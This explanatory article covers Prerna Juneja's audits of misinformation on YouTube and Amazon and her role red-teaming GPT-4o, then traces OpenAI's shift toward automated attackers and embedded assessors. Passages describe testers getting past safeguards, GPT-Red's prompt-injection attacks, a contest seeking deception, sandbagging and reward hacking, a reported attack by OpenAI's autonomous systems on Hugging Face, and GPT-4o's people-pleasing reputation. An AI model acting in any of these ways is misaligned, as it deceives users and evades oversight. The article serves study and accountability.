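# Prerna Juneja, the red-teaming of GPT-4o and the move from platform audits to model audits

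## Auditing YouTube and Amazon for misinformation, 2020 to 2025

Prerna Juneja is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Seattle University who studies how online platforms spread misinformation (false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone means to deceive). She received her PhD in 2023 from the University of Washington, where she spent much of her doctorate measuring how many conspiracy videos and anti-vaccine books YouTube and Amazon showed users. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named her among the outside testers of its model GPT-4o. Since 2025 she has held a US grant to audit AI companion apps, which are chatbots that people use as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Misinformation researchers can help AI companies because people now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search box. Juneja already had years of experience in the skills needed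 to test a chatbot's answers on vaccines or elections, which are choosing questions likely to bring out falsehoods and grading the answers by a consistent rule.

Juneja's main method is the algorithm audit, a controlled test in which researchers vary a system's inputs and measure its outputs, without needing access to the company's code. They often use sock-puppet accounts, which they run to imitate users with a chosen profile or history. The outside testers of GPT-4o used a related method called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its developer can find and fix the faults. An auditor wants to know how often a fault appears and for which users, while a red teamer may be content to find it once.

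*Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, Juneja's dissertation (2023), covers the audits and two other projects. In one, she interviewed 14 fact-checking organizations and news agencies on four continents about how they work and what gets in their way. In the other, she and PesaCheck, Africa's largest indigenous fact-checking organization, built YouCred, software to help PesaCheck's staff find and label doubtful YouTube videos. PesaCheck tried it for nine months.

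### YouTube and five conspiracy theories, 2020

The earliest audit, *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020), tested whether a user's age, gender, location or watch history changes how much misinformation YouTube shows. A short workshop version, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), gives the design and the main numbers. Tanushree Mitra, who co-authored all four audits, chaired Juneja's doctoral committee.

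The team chose five topics that drew steady search interest between 2016 and 2018: 9/11 conspiracy theories, chemtrails (the belief that the trails behind aircraft are a secret chemical spray), the flat earth, the moon landing and vaccine controversies. They compiled 49 search queries and set up more than 150 Google accounts run by bots. Eight accounts covered every combination of two genders and four age groups. These all searched from the same place in California and paused for 20 minutes after each query so that one search would not affect the next. To test the effect of location, bots searched from the US states where interest in a topic was highest and lowest. Other accounts watched 20 popular videos on one topic before searching, either all promoting the theory, all neutral or all debunking it. The bots collected 56,475 videos, of which 2,943 were distinct. Of these, 462 were labelled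 by hand as promoting misinformation, 501 as debunking it and 1,980 as neutral.

Age, gender and location made no detectable difference to search results on brand-new accounts. Some scattered differences appeared once an account had a watch history. Male accounts mostly received more videos promoting misinformation than female accounts with the same history, for instance after watching neutral videos about vaccines. Location mattered only for recommendations about the moon landing.

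Watch history had a wider effect. With all topics combined, accounts that had watched videos promoting misinformation were recommended more of them than accounts that had watched neutral videos, an effect researchers call a filter bubble. Vaccines were an exception. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccination videos were recommended more debunking videos, which Juneja and Mitra attributed to YouTube's effort to stop recommending anti-vaccination content. The same accounts saw more anti-vaccination videos in search results than the others did, but the statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.04).

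They describe vaccines as the only exception, but their results by topic are less consistent than that. The bubble is clear for 9/11 and chemtrails, but accounts that watched flat-earth videos got fewer videos promoting the theory in their top five recommendations than the other accounts did, and the moon-landing results are mixed. The numbers do show that YouTube treated topics very differently, which they took as a sign that the company was reacting to misinformation topic by topic.

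### Scoring a ranked list

A plain count of false videos misses something, because people look mostly at the top of a page. Hussein and colleagues therefore devised a score that depends on rank, and the later YouTube audits reuse it. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, give each result a label x: +1 if it supports the false claim, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it does neither. In a list of n results, the one in place r has the weight n − r + 1, so that the top result weighs n and the last one weighs 1. The score is the weighted sum of the labels divided by the sum of the weights:

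score = [Σ xᵣ × (n − r + 1)] ÷ [n(n + 1) ÷ 2]

The score runs from −1, where every result debunks misinformation, to +1, where every result promotes it. For a page with a false video on top, then a neutral one, then two that debunk, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 4 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 1 and the weights add up to 10, so the score is +0.1. The page leans towards misinformation even though debunking videos outnumber the false one by two to one. With the order reversed, the score is −0.6.

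The score is zero for a page of ten irrelevant videos, and it can also be zero for a page on which false and debunking videos balance out, though a reader would learn very different things from the two.

### Vaccine misinformation on Amazon, 2021

In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), Juneja and Mitra moved from auditing videos to auditing products for sale. They ran the audit in two parts, one without personalization and one with it, and ended up with 4,997 labelled products.

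In the part of the audit without personalization, bots that ran on clean machines and were not logged in searched Amazon for 48 vaccine-related queries every day for 15 days in May 2020. They sorted the results by each of Amazon's five sorting options and kept the top ten each time, for a total of 36,000 results. Of the 3,180 distinct products, 10.47 per cent promoted health misinformation and 8.99 per cent debunked it. Most of the misinformative products were books and e-books, but they also included T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans and dietary supplements with unapproved medical claims.

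To score rankings, the two authors borrowed a different set of measures from earlier work on political bias in Twitter search. "Input bias" is the plain average of the labels. "Output bias" is the average of the running averages, taken from the top down. "Rank bias" is output bias minus input bias, which isolates the effect of the ordering. The four-result list above has an input bias of −0.25, an output bias of +0.31 and a rank bias of +0.56. Output bias gives more weight to the top results than the YouTube score does. With ten results, the first accounts for 29 per cent of the output bias but 18 per cent of the YouTube score. Numbers from the Amazon and YouTube papers are therefore not comparable.

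Amazon's ordering favoured misinformation. Rank bias was positive for eight of ten topics when the bots sorted by customer reviews or from low price to high, and for six of ten under "featured", the default. Only "newest arrivals" favoured products that debunk misinformation. Some of the worst pages came from loaded queries such as "anti vaccine books", where the shopper is asking for such products. It is more troubling that the word "vaccine" alone had an output bias of 0.99 when results were sorted by customer reviews.

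Product pages did worse than search. Of the 1,853 distinct products Amazon recommended on them, 240 promoted misinformation and 37 debunked it. Amazon also recommended the misinformative ones more often, so the average label was 0.109 over the distinct products but 0.417 over all 16,815 recommendations the bots recorded.

The personalization experiment ran for a week in August 2020 on 40 Amazon accounts. Each treatment account repeated one kind of action once a day, such as searching for a book, clicking on it, adding it to the cart or following its author, always with material of a single stance. Control accounts did none of this, and each had a twin that behaved identically so that the researchers could see how much results varied by chance. Under the default sort order, a control account and its twin seldom got the same results, so the experiment could not show whether those results were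 personalized. Under the other three sort orders tested, an account's history did not affect its search results.

Homepages responded only to accounts that clicked on products. When accounts clicked on misinformative books, the share of misinformation on their homepages rose until, on the fourth day, every recommendation the researchers analysed was misinformative. Accounts that also put the same books in the cart saw less misinformation. Juneja and Mitra conclude that Amazon nudges shoppers hardest when they have shown interest but no intention to buy. This conclusion deserves some caution because it rests on a chart of daily averages from two accounts for each action. The paper's statistical tests compare misinformative, neutral and debunking histories, but they do not compare clicking with adding to the cart.

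The labels are the other weakness. Juneja labelled 3,367 of the products herself, and crowd workers labelled the rest, three to a product. Six researchers had first developed the labelling scheme over several rounds, but two-thirds of the labels still depend on one person's judgement. She labelled leniently, counting all medicines as neutral, for example, so the share of misinformation is, if anything, too low. The accounts' behaviour is less realistic. The paper acknowledges that it would be hard to find a person who adds only anti-vaccine books to the cart for seven days in a row.

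Pinterest had restricted vaccine searches and Facebook had banned anti-vaccine advertisements, but the authors wrote that Amazon "has not taken any concrete steps". They counted 98 misinformative products among its sponsored recommendations and urged the company to stop selling such placements. They also proposed warnings on books by known anti-vaccine authors, a meter showing how much misinformation was on a results page, and changes to the ranking. They doubted that Amazon would do any of this without sustained pressure, and saw audits as a way to apply it.

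### Election falsehoods and YouTube's stated policy

Before the 2022 US midterm elections, YouTube promised to recommend authoritative news sources and to act against videos alleging that widespread fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, according to Tech Policy Press' *YouTube and the Big Lie*. There was reason to doubt that these promises would change much, because other researchers had repeated the 2020 audit after YouTube revised its misinformation policies and found no significant change in the amount of misinformation in search results (*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, 2022).

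For this test Juneja and colleagues replaced sock puppets with a crowd-sourced audit, which collects what a platform shows to real, recruited users. They enlisted 99 people, of whom 39 per cent were Democrats, 34 per cent independents and 26 per cent Republicans. Each installed a browser extension that worked in the background for nine days. It ran 88 search queries about the election and opened 45 widely viewed videos, 15 supporting the fraud claims, 15 opposing them and 15 neutral. From each of these "seed" videos it followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion five times in a row. It did all this in both the user's signed-in window and an incognito window, to measure the effect of personalization. Every three days it switched to seed videos with a different stance and deleted the history it had created.

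YouTube had largely kept its promise in search. Results hardly differed between the signed-in and incognito windows, and for 84 of the 88 queries they leaned towards debunking. Results for queries about voter fraud leaned that way more strongly than those for neutral queries about the election, which suggests that YouTube had given the voter fraud queries special attention.

The "up next" trails varied a great deal from user to user, but those of signed-in users contained no more misinformation than those from incognito windows. The amount depended on the starting video. Trails that began with a video supporting the fraud claims had a mean score of +0.28 for Democrats, +0.31 for Republicans and +0.33 for independents. The mean was about zero after neutral videos and about −0.5 after debunking ones. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a filter bubble in both directions, stronger on the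 debunking side.

The half of that claim about false videos looks weak. A false video in the first of five places, followed by four neutral ones, scores 5 ÷ 15, or +0.33. The published means are so close to this figure that they seem to include the seed video. The paper's breakdown of single steps within the trails also casts doubt on this half of the claim. After a false seed, 1.8 to 4.2 per cent of steps led to a false video, depending on the user's politics, while 5.5 to 8.5 per cent led to a debunking one. False videos were slightly more common after neutral seeds, at 3.3 to 5.1 per cent of steps. The bubble is real for debunking videos, since roughly a quarter of steps after a debunking seed led to another debunking video. These figures are still consistent with the paper's overall verdict that YouTube had mostly succeeded but let a small number of false videos through.

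Auditing with real users' accounts solves only part of the problem with sock puppets. The participants supplied their account histories, but the extension determined the searches and the videos watched, and the queries may not resemble what the participants would have typed. Because the seed videos were among the most viewed on the subject, YouTube may have tuned its recommendations for them. The extension gathered about 47,000 distinct videos, too many to label by hand, so the team trained a classifier on 1,741 labelled examples, and it got 9 per cent wrong. The researchers who worked out the labelling rules all leaned left or centre-left, as the authors disclose, which matters more for labelling claims about election fraud than it would for claims that the earth is flat.

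### COVID-19 searches in the United States and South Africa

Juneja's work on platforms continued after she began testing models. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) compared YouTube search results on COVID-19 in two countries. The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of ICWSM, a conference on social media research, but the study's bots ran from 30 January to 9 February 2023.

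The team placed two bots in each of three American cities (Los Angeles, Houston and Jacksonville) and three South African ones (Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town). The two bots in a city did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results would be noise. Feeding the browser false coordinates, a common shortcut, did not work because YouTube determined location from the IP address. The researchers therefore routed the traffic through local proxies, and they found only one affordable provider that covered the South African cities. PesaCheck's fact-checkers supplied eight themes of COVID-19 misinformation, such as 5G masts and Bill Gates, and the team drew 48 queries from them. Using four sort orders over ten days, the bots collected 915,440 results.

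Of the top-ten results, 31.55 per cent supported COVID-19 misinformation and 36.03 per cent opposed it. The first figure is a prevalence, the share of a defined set of tests that show a given fault, so its meaning depends on which tests are included. The researchers took queries partly from the tags on misleading videos and partly from keywords that fact-checkers use to find such videos. They also combined results from sort orders that few people use. In both countries, results leaned towards misinformation when sorted by upload date or rating, and towards debunking when sorted by relevance, the default. The figure therefore fairly measures how YouTube handles risky searches, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary viewer sees.

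Under that default order, South African bots got worse results than American ones, with an average score of −0.21 against −0.26. Jung and colleagues call this a large effect (r = 0.86). The difference was consistent, since the test statistic of zero means that every South African value in the comparison lay above every American one. But the gap was only 0.05 on a scale two points long, and it reversed over the top 40 or 50 results, where the American bots met more misinformation. Jung and colleagues think YouTube was moving such videos down the American rankings without removing them.

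The gap is small enough that labelling errors could matter. The team trained a classifier on 3,075 labelled videos, and the best version was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the same task. Further checks that allowed for these errors supported the result. Language is a more serious limitation. All the queries were in English, which about 10 per cent of South Africans speak natively at home, so the audit doesn't show how YouTube handles COVID-19 searches in Zulu or Afrikaans. Bots also can't establish how much misinformation real South Africans see compared with real Americans. Jung and colleagues write that this would require a crowd-sourced audit in both countries.

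## Red-teaming GPT-4o, 2024

Anyone can audit YouTube or Amazon without the company's permission because the products are open to the public, but only the developer can give testers access to an unreleased language model. In 2023 OpenAI published an open call for experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of people outside the company whom it invites to red-team its models.

### The OpenAI Red Teaming Network

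OpenAI had worked with outside experts before, on the image generator DALL·E 2 and on GPT-4, but the network was its first standing group. It wanted people it could call on at any stage of a model's development. The invitation to apply listed 26 fields of interest, among them chemistry, child safety, persuasion and "mis/disinformation". OpenAI looked for people with expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. Applicants did not need experience with language models.

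Members could give as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI paid them for the time they spent on its projects. They could still publish their own research. But they worked under non-disclosure agreements, their work for OpenAI could stay confidential indefinitely, and OpenAI decided who would test which model. OpenAI pointed out that it had published many earlier findings in blog posts and system cards, which describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards. But a network member has much less freedom than someone auditing a platform, who picks the target and can publish both the queries and the results.

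OpenAI presented the network's work as a complement to third-party audits rather than a form of auditing. In a footnote, it conceded that people were using "red teaming" for many things, from open-ended exploration to automated attacks by other language models. It kept the term for simplicity but said it was working towards clearer ones, partly "to avoid false assurances".

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI aimed to notify applicants by the end of the year. That fits Juneja's account that she has belonged to the network since January 2024. She writes that she tested GPT-4o with a focus on multimodality (working with several kinds of material, such as text, sound and images) and speech-to-speech (responding to spoken input with speech).

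### Four phases of testing

GPT-4o uses a single neural network for text, audio, images and video. It responds to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person in conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers tested it between early March and late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They used an internal OpenAI tool for the first three phases of testing and the iOS app for the fourth.

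| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One exchange |
| 2 | 30 | With early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One or several exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Several exchanges, in real time |

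The phases add up to 170 places, so some testers probably took part in more than one. The phased design suits a developer who wants to fix faults along the way, but testers in March and June worked on different versions with different safeguards, so nobody could pool their results into a single rate for the released model.

OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and try to get past the safeguards as it added them. They covered violent and sexual content, misinformation, bias, privacy, impersonation, copyright and people's tendency to treat the model as human, among other things. OpenAI described the testers' self-reported expertise using the same 26 fields, in the same order, as in its 2023 call, so the list doesn't show how many of them knew about misinformation.

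OpenAI lists Juneja alphabetically among 97 people under "Red Teamers" in the acknowledgements. It also credits the organisations METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. It thanks the testers for informing its risk assessments and says that taking part is not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies.

Neither Juneja nor OpenAI has published which phase she joined, what prompts she used, what she found or what terms she agreed to. Her stated focus does not show which phase it was, because all four involved speech. There is no basis for crediting her with any particular finding in the system card, including the one on misinformation. In the credits for its later model o1, OpenAI names three people who worked on external red teaming from its side but thanks the outside testers only as a group, so it is unclear whether Juneja was among them.

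### How a stray voice became a measurement

OpenAI used the testers' data to design quantitative evaluations so that it could check whether its fixes worked. People or automated graders scored the model's answers by simple criteria, such as whether it had refused. The clearest example of a finding that led to an evaluation concerns the model's own voice.

In rare cases GPT-4o began to speak in a voice like the user's without being asked. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) credits red teaming with uncovering this fault. The web version of the *GPT‑4o System Card* includes a recording of one case, in which the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of the cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, which happen when someone coughs or uses the app in a noisy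 place such as a car.

OpenAI relied on two safeguards. It trained the model on ideal answers spoken in preset voices, which were created with voice actors. It also built a classifier that checks the output against the chosen preset voice while the model is speaking and stops the conversation if the two do not match. These measures also addressed deliberate impersonation, a risk OpenAI had already identified in its work on Voice Engine, a system that generates speech from text, so it might have built the classifier even without the testers' finding. OpenAI also used the testers' recordings, which included several languages, to find differences in how well the classifier worked across languages.

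In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice (a recall of 1.0). About 4 per cent of its alarms were false in English and 5 per cent in other languages (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). Precision depends on the mix of cases in the test, which OpenAI does not give. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier also stopped about 4 per cent of the normal ones. Because wrong voices are rare in daily use, most of the conversations it cut off there would then be normal. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that the classifier was disconnecting more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

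For many other risks, OpenAI reused tests it already had. It converted written questions into speech with Voice Engine, fed them to GPT-4o and graded a transcript of the spoken answer. The results for harmful requests differ between the two versions of the card, though both are dated 8 August 2024. In the PDF, OpenAI reports that 95 per cent of text answers and 93 per cent of spoken answers were not unsafe, while the web version gives 99 and 100 per cent. In both, OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained into the text model carried over to speech.

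That conclusion holds for clean, synthetic speech. OpenAI notes that such tests may miss the background noise, cross-talk and varied intonation of real conversation. It also saw anecdotal evidence that safeguards weakened when the audio was poor or when someone interrupted the model.

### Falsehoods spoken aloud

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI lists this among the risks for which safeguards were "nascent or still in development" and notes that its text models had the same weakness. Some testers worried that falsehoods would be more persuasive or harmful in speech, especially if a user told the model to speak emotively.

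Producing a conspiracy theory is more serious than repeating a falsehood, because the model supplies new material. Someone who asks the model to repeat a false sentence already has the sentence, so the danger lies mostly in playing the recording to others. A false answer to an innocent question would be worse still, as with Amazon's results for the word "vaccine". OpenAI reports spoken tests of trivia and general knowledge, but none on contested subjects such as vaccines or elections.

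It also gives no misinformation rate, though it does give rates for other faults. An early version of GPT-4o, for example, correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83 per cent of the tests that called for a refusal, and the released version did so in 98 per cent. The closest measure for falsehoods is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 81.4 per cent of them correctly in English, almost exactly the same as GPT-4, but only 55.4 per cent in Amharic and 51.1 per cent in Yoruba. The questions were given as text, with no attempt to push the model into a falsehood. The testers showed that GPT-4o could be prompted to produce misinformation, but how often this would happen remains unknown.

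OpenAI answered the worry about persuasion with a study it had run under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging catastrophic risks. The study had more than 3,800 participants, all from US states without a close Senate race. It compared GPT-4o with humans, both in audio clips and in spoken conversations with participants. OpenAI measured how far the clips and conversations shifted participants' hypothetical party preferences immediately and a week later.

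| | Immediate effect | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human ones, and its clips had 78 per cent. Speech was therefore a low risk under thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance. Text was rated slightly higher, at the bottom of the medium band. In a separate study of political opinions, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Persuasion was the only one of the framework's four categories in which GPT-4o scored above low. The highest category determines the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated a medium risk, the highest level at which OpenAI allowed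 a release.

The speech study is some evidence against the idea that a synthetic voice is especially persuasive. But it compared a machine's voice with a human's, while the testers feared that a falsehood would persuade more people in speech than in text. The lower rating for speech does not settle that question either, because OpenAI used different methods for the two. It measured opinions on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage in the text study, and party preference in the speech study.

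A change in party preference is also a poor measure of whether someone believes something false, because a listener could come to believe that a vaccine is dangerous and still support the same party. The testers were concerned about false claims and emotive speech, but OpenAI does not report that GPT-4o produced either in the study. OpenAI's usual method of grading speech from transcripts would not have helped, since an impassioned answer and a flat one can have the same transcript. A more direct test would give people the same false claim in writing, in a neutral voice and in an emotional voice, then ask whether they believed it, both immediately and some weeks later.

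The human benchmark is also lenient, because a chatbot about two-thirds as persuasive as a person could still have more influence overall by holding far more conversations.

### Emotional reliance and GPT-4o's later history

During early testing, which included red teaming and tests with internal users, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI described the cases as apparently benign but wanted to see how such effects developed over longer periods and among more varied users. It thought a chatbot's company might benefit lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships. It also thought a model that could remember details about its users could encourage dependence. OpenAI did not say how many cases it saw. Four months of testing by people looking for faults could not have shown much about how attachments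 form in ordinary use.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o complicated OpenAI's attempt to withdraw it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, during the launch of GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that some had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please people. OpenAI (2026) also cited some subscribers' requests for more time to move their creative work to other models. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, on 13 February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reported that many users wrote of their grief on Reddit, but such posts cannot show how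 common the attachment was or whether the model's voice had contributed to it.

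## How OpenAI's outside testing changed, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI held a public red-teaming contest, trained a model to attack its other models and agreed to let staff from four outside organizations work inside the company. Individual experts still took part in testing, but OpenAI said less about them in its announcements.

### How a red-teaming campaign works

A few months after the GPT-4o tests, Lama Ahmad and three colleagues described OpenAI's general method in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They give four reasons for inviting outsiders. Testers may discover new risks, as they did when GPT-4o copied voices. They may also find ways around safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL·E, for example, got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Some testers bring knowledge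 the company lacks, such as expertise in regional politics, law or medicine. Finally, independent experts can reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest" in judging a model's risks, though critics dispute this benefit more than the others.

OpenAI's teams usually choose the first areas to test, because they know the early results and have expectations about what the model can do. They then look for testers with matching expertise. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power, while for DALL·E 3 they wanted people who knew about misleading images and biased depictions. Testers can suggest other areas once they start work.

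Each model version has drawbacks for testing. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it is harder to use and behaves differently from the eventual product. Later versions let testers check whether the model refuses harmful requests, but may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that OpenAI adds at release. Testers can examine exactly what users get only after release, when people are already using the product.

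Testers receive instructions that may describe the model, its safeguards and the risks OpenAI cares about most. In exploratory work they can try what they like, while in more structured work OpenAI specifies which subjects to test and what kinds of attacker to imagine. In some campaigns testers get programming access so they can run many prompts automatically. In others they use the ordinary product or a special platform that shows several answers side by side. They usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, and how serious they think it is and why.

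OpenAI's staff then check each example against the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. They can also turn the testers' prompts into a repeatable test. With DALL·E 3, testers had found gaps in areas including images prone to spreading misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 had refused the forbidden prompts or rewritten them enough.

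Such a test produces a rate, as an audit does, but its prompts are based on attacks that testers devised, and OpenAI's policy sets the standard for passing. A red teamer can argue that an answer is misleading, but OpenAI decides whether it counts as a fault. By contrast, Juneja and her co-authors wrote their own rules for labelling YouTube videos.

Ahmad and her colleagues acknowledge other limits. Red teaming costs a lot, its results go out of date when the model changes, and the material can harm testers psychologically. Publishing a successful attack may help people misuse the model. Early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, testers also need more expertise to judge the answers. They conclude that red teaming needs to go together with "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it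 uncovers.

### Who controls the results

OpenAI picks the testers, sets the scope and has a say in what they publish, which makes it hard to call their work an independent audit. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025), who has led red-teaming work in the technology industry, asked who decides what counts as evidence, which risks deserve attention and how findings affect decisions. She wanted OpenAI to publish which risks it had chosen to fix and whether testers' findings had led to changes or only to documentation. Without that information, she argued, it is difficult to tell real safety work from "accountability theater".

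OpenAI set out its position three months later in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It wants outside assessors to confirm its safety claims or add to the evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots. It shares confidential information under non-disclosure agreements, and reviews assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test advanced models, have published reports under this arrangement. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

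In the same post, OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red teaming, which it describes as a way to stress-test safeguards in detail and collect data for future evaluations. Ahmad and her colleagues had listed independent assessment as one of the purposes of red teaming, but by late 2025 OpenAI was presenting such assessment mainly as work for specialist organizations.

OpenAI also published illustrative excerpts from its contracts. One allows assessors to use their work in non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing, and it treats everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Another ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, though not for trade secrets, and exempts academic publications based on the publicly available version. Under the second excerpt, a researcher who noticed a fault before release could repeat the test on the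 public model and publish the result without approval, though the fault might be gone by then. Members of the Red Teaming Network may have signed different terms.

The published reports are evidence that OpenAI lets outsiders describe problems with its models. They can't show what OpenAI has declined to approve, and the rule on payment doesn't cover who chose the question. The critics are right that this falls short of an independent audit, even where the testing is good.

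### A public contest and an automated attacker

The contest that prompted Weedon's article removed one of OpenAI's controls. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone could download, run and modify. It offered $500,000 in prizes on the competition site Kaggle for previously unreported vulnerabilities. The areas of interest included deception, deliberate underperformance in tests, and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

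Entrants could see the model without an invitation, but OpenAI still defined what they should look for. Weedon noted that the contest did not emphasise harmful misinformation or emotional attachment to chatbots, and that it was unclear which flaws counted as already known. She welcomed the wider participation but worried that dramatic, hypothetical threats were drawing attention away from harms already happening.

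The contest's demand for novelty also suits a red teamer better than an auditor. Another example of a model giving a false answer about vaccines would be unlikely to win a prize, because the fault is already familiar, but an auditor would want to know how often it happens. Researchers could study that question outside the contest because the weights were public. Releasing the weights also meant that OpenAI could no longer withdraw the models or enforce safeguards on other people's copies.

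By 2026 OpenAI was also automating much of the search for attacks. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), it argued that human red teaming takes too long and produces too few examples to train a model's defences. GPT-Red is an internal model that learns by attacking other models. It earns a reward when it causes a failure, while the defending models earn one for resisting and completing their original task. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

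In one comparison, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, against 13 per cent for human red teamers. The scenarios involved prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI could define success in advance, for example as getting the agent to send a file to the wrong place. Success is harder to define for a misleading answer about an election, because the answer may contain only true statements but leave out the one that matters. The result is therefore strong evidence for automating the search for prompt injections, but little evidence about whether a misinformation audit can be automated. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

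### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which an outsider testing only the final version cannot judge. Apollo was seeking such access itself, but its argument about timing is sound. Even GPT-4o's red teamers, some of whom started early, tested the model's behaviour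 rather than OpenAI's internal controls.

Ahmad then published OpenAI's principles for outside assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that Ahmad asked assessors to examine the company's "safety cases", structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

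On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its description of their work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

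The fourth assessor, Transluce, is a non-profit research lab that will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December, take no payment from OpenAI and need the company's approval before they start. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

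Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction because nobody outside the company can test them independently. However, Transluce may report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will have some idea of what is missing.

Apollo Research has similar rights. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with permission to explain publicly the limits on its work. Apollo plans two reports. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm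 something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

These publication terms are better than those OpenAI offered its network of individual testers, but the assessors have less access than employees. Transluce says this about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

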